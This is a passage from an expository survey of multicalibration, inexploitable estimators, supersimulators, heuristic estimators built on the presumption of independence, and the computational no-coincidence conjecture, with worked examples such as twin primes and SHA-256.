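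The weight in this formula depends only on P(x) for our own rule, so ordinary calibration is enough there, and only on x for the rival, where multiaccuracy is enough. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses this division for arbitrary bounded costs. Calibration and multiaccuracy together are easier to achieve than full multicalibration. The argument also works for Kosoy and Appel's inexploitable estimators if the costs and the rival rule are efficient to compute, since a trader can then use both weights. Their choice of squared error is therefore less restrictive than it looks.

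### Comparison with inexploitable estimators

Kosoy and Appel's inexploitable estimators meet a condition of the same form as multicalibration. For every efficient trader S, E[(P(x) − f(x)) S(x, P(x))] has absolute value at most ε(k), where P − f is the error and S is the weight on it. The two conditions differ in which tests they include and how large an error they allow.

| | Multicalibration | Inexploitability |
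|---|---|---|
| Tests | A class fixed in advance | Every efficient algorithm |
| Permitted error | A number, such as 0.05 | A function that vanishes as k grows, and can differ for each test |
| Average taken over | Inputs with the same prediction | All inputs |
| Complexity of P | Usually somewhat higher than that of the tests | Lower than that of many of the tests |

Inexploitability and multicalibration each imply a form of the other. Suppose an inexploitable estimator P outputs v on a share α of the inputs. Its multicalibration error at v is then at most ε(k)/α, because otherwise a trader who trades only at price v could make a profit of more than ε(k). The argument is much the same as for calibration. Conversely, if P is multicalibrated, a trader whose strategy at each price is a test from the class can make a profit of at most ε, apart from any profit at prices that occur too rarely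 to count.

Giving the tests P(x) as an input makes a difference only when they are too simple to compute it. Kosoy and Appel's traders can compute P(x) if P is deterministic, so multiaccuracy and this form of multicalibration are then equivalent for them.

This comparison comes directly from the definitions. The literature survey in Dwork and Tankala's *Supersimulators* (2025) doesn't mention optimal estimators, but it covers several related results. One is that a neural network with the lowest squared error for its size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. This resembles the theorem that an optimal estimator is nearly inexploitable.

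### Tests larger than the predictor

The regularity lemma gives a predictor that is larger than the tests it passes. Trevisan and colleagues show that we can't, in general, improve this to a predictor of fixed polynomial size that passes every polynomial-size test. For any size s, there is a function f that a circuit of size only about n·s can compute, but that has almost no correlation with any circuit of size s. If we use f itself as a test, every predictor of size s fails it.

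This counterexample fixes the size first and then the function. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) reverses the order, so the size can depend on f. Every f then has a *supersimulator*, a predictor that passes tests much larger than itself. For example, every f has a predictor of some polynomial size s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰ with tolerance 0.1.

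To see why, let K be slightly more than 100 and consider the best predictors of sizes s, s^K, s^(K²) and so on. If a test of size s¹⁰⁰ catches the best predictor of size s, repairing it once gives a predictor that fits within the next size and has a squared error at least 0.01 lower. This can happen at most 100 times, so at one of the first 101 sizes, no such test exists. Kosoy and Appel's special error class relies on a similar counting argument, since an estimator's error can't keep falling substantially every time we raise its budget to a fixed power.

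Dwork and Tankala bound the size by n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰ in this example, and the exponent grows exponentially with 1/ε². The result therefore covers any constant tolerance, but not one that shrinks like 1/n. Inexploitability requires errors to vanish, but gives weaker guarantees about when they become small.

Supersimulators are still useful in proofs. Suppose an observer gets k samples and has to decide which of two distributions they came from. Dwork and Tankala replace each distribution with a substitute that is indistinguishable from it. The best advantage that circuits of a suitable size can achieve on the original samples is within kε of the best advantage that an observer with unlimited time can achieve on the substitutes. This lets us study a bounded observer with ordinary statistics.

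All these results show that good predictors exist, but finding one can be hard. Step 2 of the repair algorithm requires solved examples and a way to search the class of tests. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that learning the predictor from examples can be hard even if f belongs to the class of tests, as with pseudorandom functions.

### Estimates that rest on arguments

Some questions come with no solved examples at all. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output has 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input give an output of all zeros? Trying inputs at random is hopeless, because there are 2²⁵⁶ of them. But if the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that at least one is all zeros is

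$$1-\left(1-2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}}\approx1-\frac1e\approx63\%$$

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses this example to show how much we can get from one principle, the *presumption of independence*. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying the two, and we revise the estimate if we later notice a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier described the same rule informally.

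Their main example is *twin primes*, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 7614829, about 6.31% of numbers are prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, 100,000 consecutive values of x would give about 100,000 × 0.0631² ≈ 398 twin pairs. But the two events are connected through small divisors:

- **Divisibility by 2.** If x is prime, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 797.
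- **Divisibility by 3.** A random number avoids divisibility by 3 with probability 2/3. If x is a prime above 3, then x + 2 avoids it with probability only 1/2. Multiplying by 3/4 gives 597.
- **Divisibility by 5.** The probability falls from 4/5 to 3/4, and multiplying by 15/16 gives 560.

Continuing the correction through all the primes gives about 526, 32% more than the first estimate. For x up to 10 million, the uncorrected method predicts about 44,500 pairs and the corrected one about 58,750. The actual number is 58,980. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument gives the claim a probability of 1.

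That probability doesn't allow for mistakes in the argument. The same first step also predicts 398 pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, and infinitely many overall. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. With twin primes, we can't rule out an undiscovered connection that would change the estimate just as drastically.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

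A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proof and decides whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments like the one about twin primes. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and output its best estimate in light of them. It wouldn't look for arguments itself. They list six properties it should have:

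1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, it never gives a negative estimate.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
6. It multiplies estimates when no argument connects the two quantities.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and we can't prove anything else about them. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) then each get the estimate 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, so the method fails the second requirement.

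Another candidate estimates how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. For one small circuit with three inputs, it gives 30/64 instead of the correct 2/8 because two of the gates share an input. Christiano and colleagues also designed an estimator that tracks whichever correlations appear in the arguments, but its probability estimates are often below 0 or above 1.

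They deliberately left out the requirement that every valid argument improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true facts to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator.

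Logical induction doesn't solve this problem. It learns which methods have predicted well, so it might give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes after enough of them succeed. But it wouldn't change its probability just because someone presented the argument.

### Estimating one's own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments about these digits, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to 78, the correct answer. Before any of these proofs are given, there is no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall, so the estimator's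 estimate of its own later estimate should also be 90.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. For any smaller set Π′ contained in Π, the requirement is

$$G\left(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\right)=G(Y\mid\Pi')$$

This is modeled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A related requirement, *error orthogonality*, is that the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate it could make from some of the same arguments.

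An estimator might cheat to meet these requirements by recognising when the expression is one of its own estimates and outputting its current estimate of Y. The requirements also do little to constrain estimates of ordinary expressions, because each requirement involves the estimator's own code.

To avoid both difficulties, Christiano and colleagues borrow multiaccuracy. They choose a distribution over expressions Y and require the actual error to be uncorrelated with certain predictors X:

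$$\mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[(Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\,X\right]=0$$

This works well for one predictor but becomes difficult when we combine several. The test case is the average product of n correlated, normally distributed variables. This average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, so it has three terms for n = 4 and 654,729,075 for n = 20. An argument might give a quick way to add up a large, well-organised subset of them.

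Suppose two arguments each cover 300 terms. We should add their results if they have no terms in common and average them if they cover the same terms. If they share 100 terms, the best combination gives each result a weight of 3/4. We therefore need to know the size of the overlap, but Christiano and colleagues prove that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. In their construction, one set of terms represents the possible values of the variables, the other represents the ways to satisfy each condition, and every solution is a term in both.

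This rules out an efficient general method for finding the best *weighted sum*, unless such counting problems are easy. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the estimates is exactly accurate either. Approximate accuracy is possible when the arguments don't overlap too much, but Christiano and colleagues leave the general case open.

Their other test case is the permanent of a matrix. A weighted sum of three simple predictors can be accurate on average, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, even though the permanent of such a matrix is obviously positive. A natural alternative avoids negative estimates but isn't accurate. This doesn't rule out an estimator that does both, but the two cases led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that the approach based on accuracy is unlikely to succeed.

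### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Good estimates can rest on arguments only if the relevant arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Most mathematicians believe on similar grounds that pi is normal. If 11% of its digits were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

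The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns a special case of this idea into a precise conjecture. It concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate can be undone, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output. For a random permutation of the strings, the probability of the coincidence is therefore about

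$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}$$

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker, given a circuit and an explanation, accepts at least one polynomial-length explanation for each circuit with the coincidence, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. If the checker also had to reject every explanation for every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

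The weaker version allows explanations that are plausible but wrong. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the coincidence. The checker must accept every circuit with the coincidence, so it will probably also accept some similar circuits without it.

The conjecture's wording took several attempts. An earlier version used ordinary circuits and required an explanation whenever a circuit always outputs 1. But many random circuits are constant, so a constant output is hardly a coincidence, and a checker could do well by trying a few inputs. The Alignment Research Center warns that some clever sampling method might also make the current version trivially true. It also thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because they may be unable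 to rule out a circuit that has the property by pure chance.

A follow-up forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under a further assumption. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest replacing random circuits with random neural networks, whose behaviour the Alignment Research Center ultimately wants to explain. They prove that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function max(0, z) averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after we subtract that amount.

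The Alignment Research Center has since proposed a *matching sampling principle*, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The principle is a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well.
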